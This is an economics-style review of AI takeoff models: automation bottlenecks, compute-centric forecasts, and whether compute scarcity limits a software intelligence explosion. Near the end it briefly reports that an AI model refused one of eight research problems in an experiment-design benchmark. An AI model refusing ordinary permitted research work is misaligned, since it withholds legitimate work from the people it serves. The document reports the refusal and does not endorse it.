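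Without bottlenecks, growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns. Suppose that each time technology doubles, the next 1% of progress takes twice as much research. If the same doubling raises research effort 1.5-fold through better AI and another 1.5-fold through bigger budgets, effort rises 2.25-fold. This is more than the twofold increase needed to keep growth steady, so growth accelerates. With only one loop, effort would rise 1.5-fold and growth would slow down.

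In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that full automation of software research, together with 5% automation in other sectors, leads to a singularity within six years. That is far sooner than in either of Jones and Tonetti's simulations. But the simulation assumes full automation of software research, so the six years don't include the time needed to achieve it.

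Bottlenecks weaken the loops, because more AI labor adds little while people still do essential tasks. Davidson and colleagues show that the explosion still happens if automation advances fast enough. For that, the ratio of human to automated tasks has to shrink at least (1 − σ) times as fast as AI labor grows relative to human labor.

The condition follows from the model of Aghion and colleagues, if AI labor takes the place of machines. Let β be the automated share of tasks, M the amount of AI labor and L the amount of human labor. Then

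spending on automated tasks / spending on human tasks = [ (β/(1 − β)) / (M/L)^(1 − σ) ]^(1/σ)

More AI labor lowers this ratio (the Baumol effect), while more automation raises it. The two effects balance when β/(1 − β) grows (1 − σ) times as fast as M/L. If automation is slower than that, spending shifts toward the human tasks until they determine how fast the whole economy grows. If it is at least that fast, AI labor's share of the economy doesn't fall, however abundant AI labor becomes.

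Suppose AI labor doubles every year relative to human labor. For automation to keep up at σ = 0.5, the ratio of human to automated tasks has to fall by a factor of 2^0.5, or about 29%, each year. The next table starts with AI doing half the tasks and shows the largest share that people can still be doing later if automation keeps this pace.

| Years | AI labor relative to the start | σ = 0.9 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3 |
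|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 48% | 41% | 38% |
| 5 | 32 | 41% | 15% | 8% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 33% | 3% | 0.8% |

For comparison, ChatGPT's estimates for Jones and Tonetti imply that the ratio fell by about 3% a year between 1950 and 2023. At σ = 0.5, automation would have to go roughly ten times as fast if AI labor doubled every year, though the number of machines didn't grow that quickly in the past. The required rate is lower when AI labor grows more slowly. If it grew by only 10% a year, the ratio would need to fall by just under 5% a year.

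The last few tasks matter a lot in this race. Cutting the human share of tasks from 2% to 1% contributes about as much as cutting it from two thirds to a half, since each roughly halves the ratio of human to automated tasks. If machines take over the easy tasks first, keeping up the required rate gets harder every year, and if some essential tasks always need people, automation eventually falls behind, though this could happen very late. At σ = 0.5, if AI perfects every task except those that make up 1% of costs, the economy can still grow to a hundred times its size before it reaches the ceiling. A similar race takes place within AI research, where Tadepalli finds that growth slows if the human share of tasks shrinks too slowly.

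### Is the list of tasks fixed?

Both the historical estimate and the race against bottlenecks assume a fixed set of tasks. For the car industry, Jones and Tonetti told ChatGPT to include only tasks that existed in 1950 and still exist, which rules out work such as repairing a computer. They treat an invention as a new way to do an old task. For example, farmers once tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox and plow, and now with a GPS-guided tractor.

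People may find new work as machines take over the old. Aghion and colleagues describe a proposal by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that the economy may invent new tasks as quickly as it automates existing ones, which would keep the automated share of tasks constant. If the new tasks were essential and went to people, automation could never eliminate the bottlenecks. But Jones and Tonetti point out that when tasks are complements, an additional task can easily reduce output, since it is one more link that can hold up the rest. It is also not obvious that new tasks would go to people, since an AI that learns quickly might do them from the beginning.

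Some of the tasks AI hasn't mastered may not hold back the economy. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, distinguishes bottleneck work, which is necessary for unlimited growth, from supplementary work, which is not. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, restates the formal definition, under which a task is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that task, or the value of one more unit of it, also grows without limit. Live theater might be supplementary, since the economy could still produce ever more steel, medicine and computing if the number of performances never rose again.

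Restrepo assumes that AI can do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power. As computing power expands, the economy automates all bottleneck work, while people may keep some supplementary work permanently. Output grows in proportion to computing power and labor, and labor's share of income falls to zero. Restrepo suggests that "much of today's work may not be essential for future growth" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

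In the function that Jones and Tonetti use, by contrast, every task is a bottleneck when σ is below one. If Restrepo is right that some work is supplementary, the number of tasks people still do is a poor guide to whether growth will stall. Growth could continue without limit while people do 30% of today's tasks, or stall while they do 1%, depending on which tasks those are.

The model assumes that AI will manage the bottleneck work, so the distinction does not establish that it will. Bara drops this assumption for physical work. In a numerical example, a unit of physical work takes ten million times as much computation as a unit of cognitive work, and computing power grows by 22% a year. AI can take over the cognitive half of the economy after about 12 years and the physical half after about 92. If computing power doubled every year instead, the 92 years would fall to 27. If some essential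 physical tasks remain impossible for machines, workers keep a positive share of income indefinitely.

The answer also depends on which kind of output is measured. If richer people spend most of their extra income on human care and live performance, GDP growth may slow as Baumol described. The production of chips, robots and weapons could still accelerate, since it doesn't depend on those services. GDP forecasts could then miss much of what people mean by takeoff.

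### Does the historical pace still apply?

Peter McCluskey (2026), on the blog *Bayesian Investor*, expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. He mostly accepts the model's logic but disputes the speed of automation. He thinks AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, from systems built for one job to systems whose learning carries over to others. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of the effect.

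Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people will probably do for at least several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten classroom. McCluskey predicts that general-purpose robots will let AI exceed human productivity by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires. He concedes that care for dementia patients might resist automation, but says growth does not depend on it. Such care is similar to what Restrepo calls supplementary work.

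McCluskey's criticism of the historical trend is reasonable. A rate of 1.7% a year averages over tractors, conveyor belts and spreadsheets, each of which did a narrow range of things. If a single system can learn most tasks, that record doesn't show how quickly it will. His own forecast has less support. He relies on the rapid growth in the length of software tasks that AI can complete, and largely asserts that physical work will follow the same trend. A robot that can rewire a building in 2030 needs hands and sensors as well as software. McCluskey considers the hardware relatively ordinary engineering, but it may still take longer than four years.

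In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model an economy in which automating one task does help to automate others. AI learns each task from the data generated by doing it, and some of the data are useful for related tasks. If a chain of related tasks connects every pair of tasks in the economy, machines eventually take over almost everything, whatever the value of σ. Strong complementarity can even help, because the economy then has to produce more of the tasks for which data are scarce, and this generates the data that machines need to learn them.

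Automation slows toward the end, though. With a fixed stock of capital, the human share of tasks falls as a power of time. If it fell in proportion to 1/t, for example, it would halve between year 10 and year 20 and then take until year 40 to halve again. A steady fall of 29% a year could not last under such a rule. Farboodi and colleagues nevertheless find that growth explodes in finite time once the economy can also accumulate capital. They also describe economies in which a core of closely related sectors automates quickly while people still do most of the work elsewhere, so fast early automation in the core is weak evidence about how quickly other sectors will automate.

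McCluskey also argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human. σ would then no longer determine how much human labor limits output, but it would still determine how much any other scarce input does. Aghion and colleagues note that computers have become about 10¹¹ times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have improved only modestly and face thermodynamic limits. A superintelligence would face the same limits. McCluskey expects energy to be among the weak links after 2030. The estimate in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* implies that energy production would grow by less than 41% a year, on average, in the first two years after full automation. An energy constraint of that size would rule out the most extreme forecasts but still allow the 30% growth that McCluskey predicts.

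## What do compute-centric takeoff models assume about strong and weak capabilities?

If the historical pace of automation is a poor guide to the future, forecasters need another way to estimate when AI will be able to do each task. Compute-centric models base this estimate on the computing power used to train AI. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) sets out a detailed model of this kind. Takeoff again means the time AI takes to go from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks.

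### Effective compute and the gap

The effective compute of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it uses, multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms relative to those of 2020. If algorithms become ten times as efficient, each operation counts as ten. Three things can therefore increase it:

effective compute = software efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do every cognitive task as well as a human professional would take 10³⁶ operations to train with 2020 algorithms. The largest published training run in mid-2022 used about 3 × 10²⁴. AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks would take about 10³², where "readily" means that organizations could profitably put the AI to work with less than a year of engineering and reorganization. The ratio between the two requirements, here 10,000, is the effective-compute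 gap. Davidson considered any ratio from 10 to 10⁸ plausible.

The model gives every other task a threshold by interpolating between these points, a method that Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* calls "pretty hacky". The report illustrates this with a picture by the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which human abilities form a landscape and AI is a rising flood. The water covers arithmetic and chess early and reaches science and art much later. The water level is effective compute, which alone determines which tasks AI can do, so AI masters them in a fixed order. The size of the gap measures how far the hardest tasks lag behind the easier ones.

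Automating a task also requires enough computers to run AI in place of everyone who does it, but Davidson found that this requirement rarely delays automation in the model.

### From automation back to compute

The length of takeoff is the size of the gap divided by the speed at which effective compute grows. Davidson's first estimate assumes that AI does not help speed up this growth. Once companies and governments recognize what advanced AI is worth, they invest much more in it. The effective compute of the largest training run then grows about fivefold a year, partly because developers devote a growing share of the world's chips to a single run. When that share reaches its limit, growth slows to about 2.5-fold a year. Crossing a 10,000-fold gap takes roughly eight years.

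AI shortens this time through a feedback loop. A larger training run produces AI that can do more of the tasks in chip and software research, and more effective compute also lets developers run more copies of the AI on each task. The resulting improvements in chips and algorithms raise effective compute again. AI also increases GDP, which pays for more chips.

The *Takeoff speeds report* explains the loop with a simplified formula in which σ between tasks is 1. If L is the number of human researchers, C is the effective compute that runs AI researchers, and f is the share of tasks that AI does, then

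research input = L^(1 − f) · C^f

AI's contribution to the growth of research input is f times the growth rate of C. If C grows 100% a year and growth in human investment raises research input by 25% a year, AI contributes more than the growth in human investment once it does over 25% of the tasks. With σ below one, this point comes later because the tasks people still do limit total research input.

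Davidson's full model sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) at about 0.67. It also models human investment more carefully than the eight-year estimate does, which lengthens takeoff without automation to 12 years. Automation shortens this to about five years.

Davidson then ran 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn assumptions. The median takeoff lasted 2.9 years, while a tenth took less than 0.8 years and a tenth took more than 12.5. The median date for full automation was 2043. In June 2023, after adjusting for things the model leaves out, Davidson gave a median estimate of three years for tasks in the whole economy and five for tasks in software and hardware research. Davidson described these probabilities as "massively in flux". They rested partly on a deliberately cautious assumption that software efficiency doubles every 2.5 years without extra investment, although most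 measurements in specific areas of AI showed it doubling every one to two years.

### How much does σ matter?

Suppose AI takes over a share x of all tasks and people move to the rest. Output rises at least by a factor of 1/(1 − x), even if σ is zero, because more people now work on each remaining task. If AI labor then becomes unlimited, output rises by a factor of

[1/(1 − x)]^(1/(1 − σ))

This is Jones and Tonetti's formula for perfected tasks, plus the gain from workers who change tasks. The table shows the maximum effect of partial automation at different values of σ.

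| Share automated | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.61 | σ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 5.9 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 7.2 | 35 | 64 |
| 90% | 10 | 27 | 366 | 1,000 |

The same formula applies to research, where output is the amount of research done in a year. The formula somewhat overstates the gain, because Davidson's model also includes tasks that only equipment can do, and because people in real organizations need time to change jobs. Even so, automating 90% of research tasks would greatly speed up research at any of these values.

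This helps explain why other assumptions in the model matter more than σ. When Davidson ranked the parameters by their effect on takeoff speed, the training requirement for full automation came first, the effective-compute gap second, and the parameter that governs bottlenecks from unautomated research tasks sixth.

A low σ also limits output less in this model than in one with a fixed set of automated tasks, because no cognitive weak link is permanent. A task that AI can't do limits output only until effective compute passes that task's threshold, and AI's work on the tasks it can do helps to reach that threshold sooner. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson describes having worried that AI able to do 90% of tasks would be held back by the last 10%, but later came to think that such AI would accelerate research and attract enough investment for the rest to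 follow fairly soon. This argument works only if more effective compute eventually enables AI to do the last 10%.

### A narrow gap and a wide one

Suppose full automation takes 10³⁶ operations and the largest training run so far has an effective compute of 10²⁸. Human effort multiplies effective compute by ten every two years. AI contributes nothing until it can do 20% of tasks, after which progress is on average 2.5 times as fast, roughly the speedup Davidson found. The table compares three sizes of gap.

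| Gap | Compute for 20% of tasks | Years until 20% | Length of takeoff | Years until 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10³⁴ | 12 | 1.6 years | 13.6 |
| 10,000 | 10³² | 8 | 3.2 years | 11.2 |
| 1 million | 10³⁰ | 4 | 4.8 years | 8.8 |

With the narrow gap, AI is of limited use for 12 years and then learns to do most cognitive work in about 19 months. With the wide gap, takeoff lasts three times as long but ends almost five years sooner, because AI starts to help with research much earlier. In Davidson's full model, making takeoff two years shorter delays full automation by about three years, the same ratio as in this example.

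If the hardest task's compute requirement stays the same, a wider gap only means that easier tasks are automated sooner. Full automation comes later if the hardest tasks need more compute. For example, if they needed 10³⁸ operations and the 20% milestone stayed at 10³², takeoff would last 4.8 years and end after 12.8 years.

A lower σ would reduce the speedup from partial automation. If partial automation made progress only 1.5 times as fast, crossing the middle gap would take 5.3 years instead of 3.2. With no speedup, it would take eight. In this example, σ can change the length of takeoff by a few years but doesn't affect when takeoff begins.

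### Where the size of the gap comes from

Some of Davidson's evidence on the gap treats intelligence as a single quantity, including the comparison with human brains. The *Takeoff speeds report* reviews studies in which a 10% larger brain goes with about 4.5 more IQ points. If this relationship held very far beyond the data, a tenfold larger brain would add about 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to one of 155. A tenfold larger AI model takes about a hundred times as much compute to train, so the gap would be about a factor of 100. Similarly, moving from the level of an intermediate amateur at the board game Go to that of the best player in the world took between 10 and 1,000 times as much training compute.

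Comparisons across different tasks suggest a much wider gap. When the researcher Lukas Finnveden extrapolated the scores of OpenAI's GPT models on a set of language benchmarks, the hardest benchmark was projected to need about 10,000 times as much compute as the easiest for a model to pass 90%. Work in the economy varies more than these benchmarks do. Some jobs give feedback within seconds and others only after months. If AI has to learn from that feedback, the gap could be more than 100,000-fold.

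I find the second group more relevant to takeoff, because AI can be very good at some tasks and poor at most others. The report's example is the calculator, which multiplies seven-digit numbers that a person with an IQ of 45 could not multiply mentally. AI tends to do best where training data are plentiful, answers are easy to check, memory helps and mistakes do little harm. Davidson's 10,000 is a compromise between the two groups.

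Weak links within jobs push the estimate the other way. The report gives an example with 100 basic tasks, of which each job requires 90. Fitting AI into a workflow is awkward, so an employer can use it in a job only once it can do 80 of that job's 90 tasks. If AI learns the basic tasks in random order, employers can use it in few jobs until it can do nearly 90 of the 100. Most jobs then become partly automated at about the same time, and full automation follows soon after. Strong complementarity within jobs therefore delays the start of takeoff and shortens it.

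### GATE and the decision to invest

Davidson's model assumes that investment in AI speeds up once AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks, whether or not the investment would be profitable. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) makes investment part of the model. It combines compute-based AI development with a model of automation and economic growth, and includes the costs of adjusting investment.

GATE models tasks as complements, with a σ of 0.61, the value Tadepalli also uses. Within a task, AI labor can substitute for human labor once AI can do the work. The difference between 0.61 and Davidson's 0.67 matters more as more tasks are automated. With 20% of tasks automated, output can rise at most 1.8-fold at 0.61 and twofold at 0.67. With 90% automated, the limits are 366-fold and 1,000-fold.

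A lower σ should also have an indirect effect when investment responds to returns. If the remaining human tasks hold back output, partial automation earns less, and investors have less reason to pay for the next training run. A wide gap could partly offset this, since AI would earn money from the easier tasks before it could do the harder ones.

### Coding and research judgment as separate skills

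The *Takeoff Forecast* for the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* distinguishes between the skills that AI research requires. It begins with a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do the work of the best human coder in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. The forecasters estimated how long people working without AI would need to get from each milestone to the next by improving software, then adjusted for how much AI speeds up algorithmic progress. If a step would take people ten years and AI makes progress 20 times as fast, the step takes six months.

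The human-only time plays the same role as Davidson's gap, but it is measured in years of research instead of compute. A long wait between a superhuman coder and the next milestone means other research skills lag far behind coding. The forecast also assumes training compute doesn't grow after the first milestone, so all further progress has to come from better software.

AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* gave a substantial chance that a superhuman coder would arrive by 2027. Its successor, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), covers both timelines and takeoff. It puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier forecast did, in large part because it predicts that AI will speed up research less before that point.

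In the new model, AI automates coding first and then research taste, the judgment that lets a researcher choose good experiments. Automated coding can't replace taste, so what happens after coding is automated depends heavily on how quickly taste improves. The model can produce a "taste-only singularity", in which better taste alone makes progress faster and faster until it nears physical limits. This happens if m > β, where m is the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute, and β measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

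Suppose β is 1, so that each doubling of software efficiency takes twice as much research as the last. If m is 1.2, a doubling of efficiency makes taste 2.3 times as good, and the next doubling takes 13% less time. If m is 0.5, taste becomes 1.41 times as good, and the next doubling takes 41% more time.

In this calculation, taste multiplies the rest of the research effort, much as quality does in Kremer's O-ring model. But quality in that model can't exceed 100%, whereas taste can keep improving far beyond the human level, so a researcher with good enough taste can make up for a fixed supply of everything else. This assumption is much more optimistic about substitution than a σ of 0.6 between tasks, and it matters most when experiments are scarce.

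Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, chose parameter values that give a 38% chance of a taste-only singularity. In the median simulation, superintelligence (AI that is much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks) arrives five years after automated coding. Lifland's own median forecast is shorter, at two years.

The date at which coding is automated is also very uncertain. The model derives it from AI's time horizon, the length of task (measured in skilled human working time) that an AI can complete with a given probability. The evaluation organization METR found in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that a single parameter could move this date from 2028 to 2049. The parameter determines whether each doubling of the time horizon comes faster than the last.

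Small changes to such a parameter can greatly change the forecast. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the time horizon becomes infinite after five years. With a 5% reduction it takes ten years, and with no reduction the time horizon never becomes infinite. METR suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined to determine which of these is right. METR's own model treats research taste and software engineering as a single skill, so it forecasts when AI will automate research but not how fast takeoff will be afterwards.

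### What a single scale leaves out

Separating coding from judgment, or taste, lets one lag behind the other. But in the AI Futures Model, taste still improves as effective compute grows. All these models assume that enough effective compute will eventually produce any missing skill.

The assumption allows tasks to differ in difficulty and different AIs to do different tasks. In Davidson's framework, many specialized systems could together cover 100% of tasks. The assumption also fits recent AI progress, in which larger general-purpose training runs have improved many abilities at once. How closely abilities rise together has to be determined from data on AI performance, not from the model. A single scale may be good enough for estimating roughly when AI will be able to do most cognitive work.

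A single scale of effective compute is less suitable for predicting which skill AI will acquire last. In Davidson's model, an algorithm that doubles software efficiency counts as twice as much compute for every task. A real improvement might cut the compute needed to train AI to write code by a factor of ten without improving its ability to choose experiments. Treating that as a tenfold rise in effective compute would make AI seem closer to choosing experiments well than it is. Conversely, if developers aim their research at the weakest skill, AI may acquire it sooner than the scale suggests. Davidson's model allows for some of this unevenness by setting lower thresholds for AI research tasks than for other tasks, so AI might be able to do 40% of research tasks by the time it can do 20% of tasks in the economy.

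Davidson's allowance for extra thinking time has a similar weakness. Developers can often make up for a smaller training run by letting an AI think longer or try more answers. In one OpenAI experiment on math problems, generating 100 solutions and choosing the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. Davidson estimates that extra thinking time could reduce the training needed for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000, and including it brings full automation forward by about five years. But choosing the best answer requires a way to recognize it, which is often possible in math but much harder for a research plan whose value becomes clear only after a year. Extra thinking time may therefore widen the gap between strong and weak skills, while Davidson's model treats it as a general substitute for training.

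The problem is more serious if adding compute doesn't produce a skill at all. Davidson lists the absence of data and training environments among the model's limitations. An AI might need records of how thousands of long research projects turned out, and a larger training run can't produce these if nobody has collected them. In Farboodi and colleagues' model, such data come from doing related work, so how quickly the skill arrives would depend on how widely people use AI rather than how much compute they have.

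Suppose that 5% of research tasks depend on skills of this kind, and AI masters all the others. With unlimited AI labor, the amount of research done each year could still rise by a factor of up to 8,000 at Davidson's σ, 72 at a σ of 0.3, or about 20 at a σ close to zero. Even so, takeoff would never finish by Davidson's definition, because AI would never reach 100% of tasks.

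## Can more thinking replace scarce computing power in AI research?

A company running a million copies of an AI that could do every research task might soon have far more proposals for better algorithms than its computers could test. This is one of the main objections to the idea of a software intelligence explosion on fixed hardware.

According to the objection, even if the AIs designed every experiment perfectly, the pace of research would still depend on how many experiments the hardware could run. Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each new one takes more experiments than the last, and progress slows.

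### How fast could research go on fixed hardware?

Forethought quotes a version of the objection from researchers at Epoch AI. If research labor and research compute are complements, they wrote, "any software-driven acceleration could only last until we become bottlenecked on compute". They knew of no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution (σ) for AI research, so they used Oberfield and Raval's estimate of 0.7 between labor and capital in American manufacturing. They concluded that a software explosion would stall before efficiency had improved tenfold.

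In the Forethought note, Davidson uses this argument to calculate a maximum speed for research with unlimited AI labor and fixed compute. With equal weights on labor and compute, the CES function has a ceiling of 2^(σ/(1 − σ)) times today's pace. If ρ is −0.2 (σ = 0.83), the maximum is 2⁵, or 32 times today's pace. If ρ is −0.4 (σ = 0.71), it is 5.7 times. The table also gives the pace for smaller increases in labor.

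| σ | Labor × 10 | Labor × 1,000 | Labor × 100,000 | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no limit |

Forethought defines a software intelligence explosion as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of recent algorithmic progress, including threefold a year for pretraining (the first stage of training a language model) and tenfold a year for the whole development process. A 100,000-fold gain would take about ten years at the slower rate and five at the faster one. Achieving it in one year would therefore require research to average about ten or five times today's pace, respectively, even as new ideas got harder to find. A maximum speedup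 of 5.7 times is too low on the slower estimate and barely above the required average on the faster one, while a maximum of 32 times exceeds both averages by a fair margin.

The manufacturing figure is weak evidence for which maximum is right. At 0.5, the bottom of Oberfield and Raval's published range, research could reach only twice today's pace. But *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which models the effect of AI on developing economies, notes that the range describes traditional capital, not AI. Forethought adds that a washing machine factory has no clear equivalent of a small-scale experiment, and that the factory would gain much less than an AI lab from optimizing every stage of production.

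### The abacus argument

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects that the same reasoning gives absurd results from other starting points. One example is an AI company with today's employees, whose only computer is a person with an abacus. At a σ of two thirds, the formula implies that giving this company modern chips, which do around 10¹⁵ operations a second, would make its research only four times as fast. Another example is a company with today's chips and a single researcher, who thinks ten times more slowly than usual. The same formula implies that adding billions of superintelligent colleagues would make progress only four times as fast as this researcher does alone, but real companies already exceed that pace by far.

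Davidson replied that the calculation works only if neither input is already a severe bottleneck. At the abacus company, another researcher would be worth almost nothing, so labor and compute should not get equal weight. Today's AI companies pay top researchers very high salaries, and those researchers keep asking for more compute, which suggests that both inputs are valuable.

Greenblatt's historical argument is harder to answer. He estimates that in the 13 years after 2012, the compute available for AI experiments grew about 100-million-fold, while labor in frontier research grew 1,000-fold or perhaps 10,000-fold. Compute per unit of labor therefore rose at least 10,000-fold. If σ were 0.71, companies that minimize costs would have cut their spending on compute by a factor of 40 relative to salaries. If they now spend equally on both, compute would have taken about 98% of research budgets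 in 2012, but its actual share was far lower.

Davidson accepts this as a reason to expect a σ above 0.83, as long as the scarce input is compute in general. The argument is weaker if the scarce input is the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Davidson guesses that this number has fallen slightly over the past decade, because labs have increased the size of their training runs faster than their total compute.

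### What the spending of four AI companies implies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ under both interpretations in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Their method assumes that companies minimize costs. When chips get cheaper relative to researchers, a company should use more compute per researcher, and the size of the change reveals σ:

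ln(compute / labor) = constant + σ · ln(wage / price of compute)

In this baseline version, the estimated σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so labor and compute are strong substitutes. The other version replaces compute with the number of frontier experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute it uses for training, and the estimated σ was −0.10. σ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that more labor adds nothing without more frontier experiments.

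An invented example shows how the same data can support both answers. Suppose chips become ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company raises its compute per researcher a hundredfold. Since 100 is the square of 10, σ is 2. Now suppose the company's training runs have also grown a hundredfold. Each experiment of that size takes 100 times as much compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much relative to wages. The company still runs as many of these experiments per researcher as before despite the higher relative price, so σ is 0.

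Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right, and they acknowledge serious problems with their data. Their headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites. The weakest figure is research compute. A press report said OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect σ. But a constant ratio also means that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and this number is one of the two inputs in the second version, so they warn that the frontier estimate could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments used 90% of research and development compute and final training runs used 10%.

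The baseline estimate is also sensitive to the choice of method and data. When Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of compute, σ fell to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. They call this qualitatively similar, but it moves σ from above one to below one. With equal weights, it implies a maximum research pace of about 325 times today's, though the estimate is also compatible with no maximum. Using only data from 2020 onward, they estimated σ at 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. The frontier estimate stayed at or below 0.13 in all their checks.

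The baseline and Greenblatt's historical argument agree, but they aren't independent, because both rely on the fact that companies bought much more compute as it got cheaper.

### Do experiments have to be large?

The choice between the two versions depends on what researchers can learn from small experiments. If results from a model a thousandth the size of the largest one hold at full scale, a lab can run a thousand experiments with the computing power that one full-scale experiment would need. Whitfill and Wu include such a multiplier in their model, but a constant multiplier doesn't affect σ or the conditions for an explosion. The multiplier would matter if it kept growing because AI kept getting better at extrapolating from small experiments.

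Forethought argues that frontier experiments can't be the bottleneck, because algorithmic progress hasn't slowed over the past ten years even though labs have been able to run fewer such experiments. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests another explanation, which is that much of the measured progress may come from a handful of innovations that help more at larger scales. Efficiency would then have risen partly because training runs grew, and research on fixed hardware would lose that source of progress. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson also treats it as a crux of the debate whether key improvements carry over from small models to large ones.

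Better software can also reduce the compute that each experiment needs. Suppose a new algorithm halves the compute needed to train and run a model of a given ability. On the same chips, a lab can then run twice as many experiments on such models and twice as many AI researchers. The argument for a maximum speed depends on one input staying fixed, but here both inputs double.

The model in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* makes it possible to see how much this matters. If A is the quality of algorithms, then

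yearly increase in A = θ · A^φ · F(compute, labor)^λ

F is the CES function, θ is a constant, and φ measures how past progress affects the search for new ideas. λ, which is at most one, accounts for researchers getting in each other's way. Once AI can replace human researchers, labor grows in proportion to A, because better algorithms let more AIs run on the same chips. Progress becomes explosive if the right-hand side grows faster than A.

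| What happens to research compute | σ | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| It stays fixed | below 1 | φ > 1 |
| It stays fixed | 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1, where γ is the weight of compute |
| It stays fixed | above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |
| Better algorithms stretch it as much as they increase labor | any | φ + λ > 1 |

Whitfill and Wu derive the fixed-compute conditions. They find a φ above one fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then cause an explosion. The last row holds because a CES function doubles when both its inputs double, whatever σ is. If better algorithms increase effective compute in this way, complementarity does not prevent an explosion.

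That row doesn't apply if researchers always have to experiment near the frontier. Better algorithms improve the largest model as well as the experimental ones, so a lab that tests ideas on models nearly as good as its best can't run any more experiments than before.

Scarce compute can prevent an explosion even without a maximum speed. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that about two thirds of research spending at AI companies goes to compute. If σ is 1 and compute stays fixed, the effective returns to software research fall to about a third of their uncorrected value. This correction puts all of their central estimates below the threshold for an explosion, including several that were above it.

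Research also takes time. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many excellent researchers couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats methods of dividing research among more workers, such as organizing AI agents into teams as Anthropic has done, as a technology that can itself improve. It has usually improved fast enough to keep up with growth in research labor, but it might not if automation made that labor grow extremely quickly.

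### How much compute can thinking save?

Thinking can replace an experiment only if the result is predictable. Cunningham's *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* compares innovation to exploring an unknown landscape. If the landscape has a deep structure, as in protein folding, a sufficiently intelligent researcher can use known points to predict distant ones. Intelligence hardly helps when every point is unrelated to the others, as in the search for new planets, because someone has to look.

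Forethought expects AIs to save a lot of compute by having better ideas, running smaller experiments and stopping unpromising ones early. In a survey it cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at an AI company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one, and the median answer was six times. Unlimited labor could achieve about the same speedup if σ were 0.71, although the survey's baseline is a staff of median researchers rather than a real company's staff.

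For these reasons, Forethought considers a maximum speed below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, and so arrives at a σ between 0.83 and 1. This range comes from intuitions about the maximum speed, not from a measurement of σ, so a skeptic could reject it by accepting a lower maximum. Davidson puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10 to 40%.

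More recently, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI designs experiments. The AI proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate AI writes the code and runs it on a single chip for up to 40 hours. On the seven research problems it attempted (it refused an eighth), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as compute-efficient as the best human expert, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. When both used the full 40 hours, its improvement over a simple baseline was only 14% larger than the expert's.

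Jaffe and Sherburn also asked AI models to predict the scores of experiments from their descriptions and from earlier results. The best models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of a naive guess and the limit set by random variation, so at least some AI research has structure that intelligence can exploit.

These problems are small, and their scores are reliable and quick to obtain. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method for four of them, the compute efficiency of two models fell by roughly half, though with so few problems the drop wasn't statistically significant. They also classified 540 of the AI-submitted solutions and found that none contained a component new to the literature. The human experts produced none either, so the test provides little evidence about whether more thinking can save compute when progress requires a new idea.

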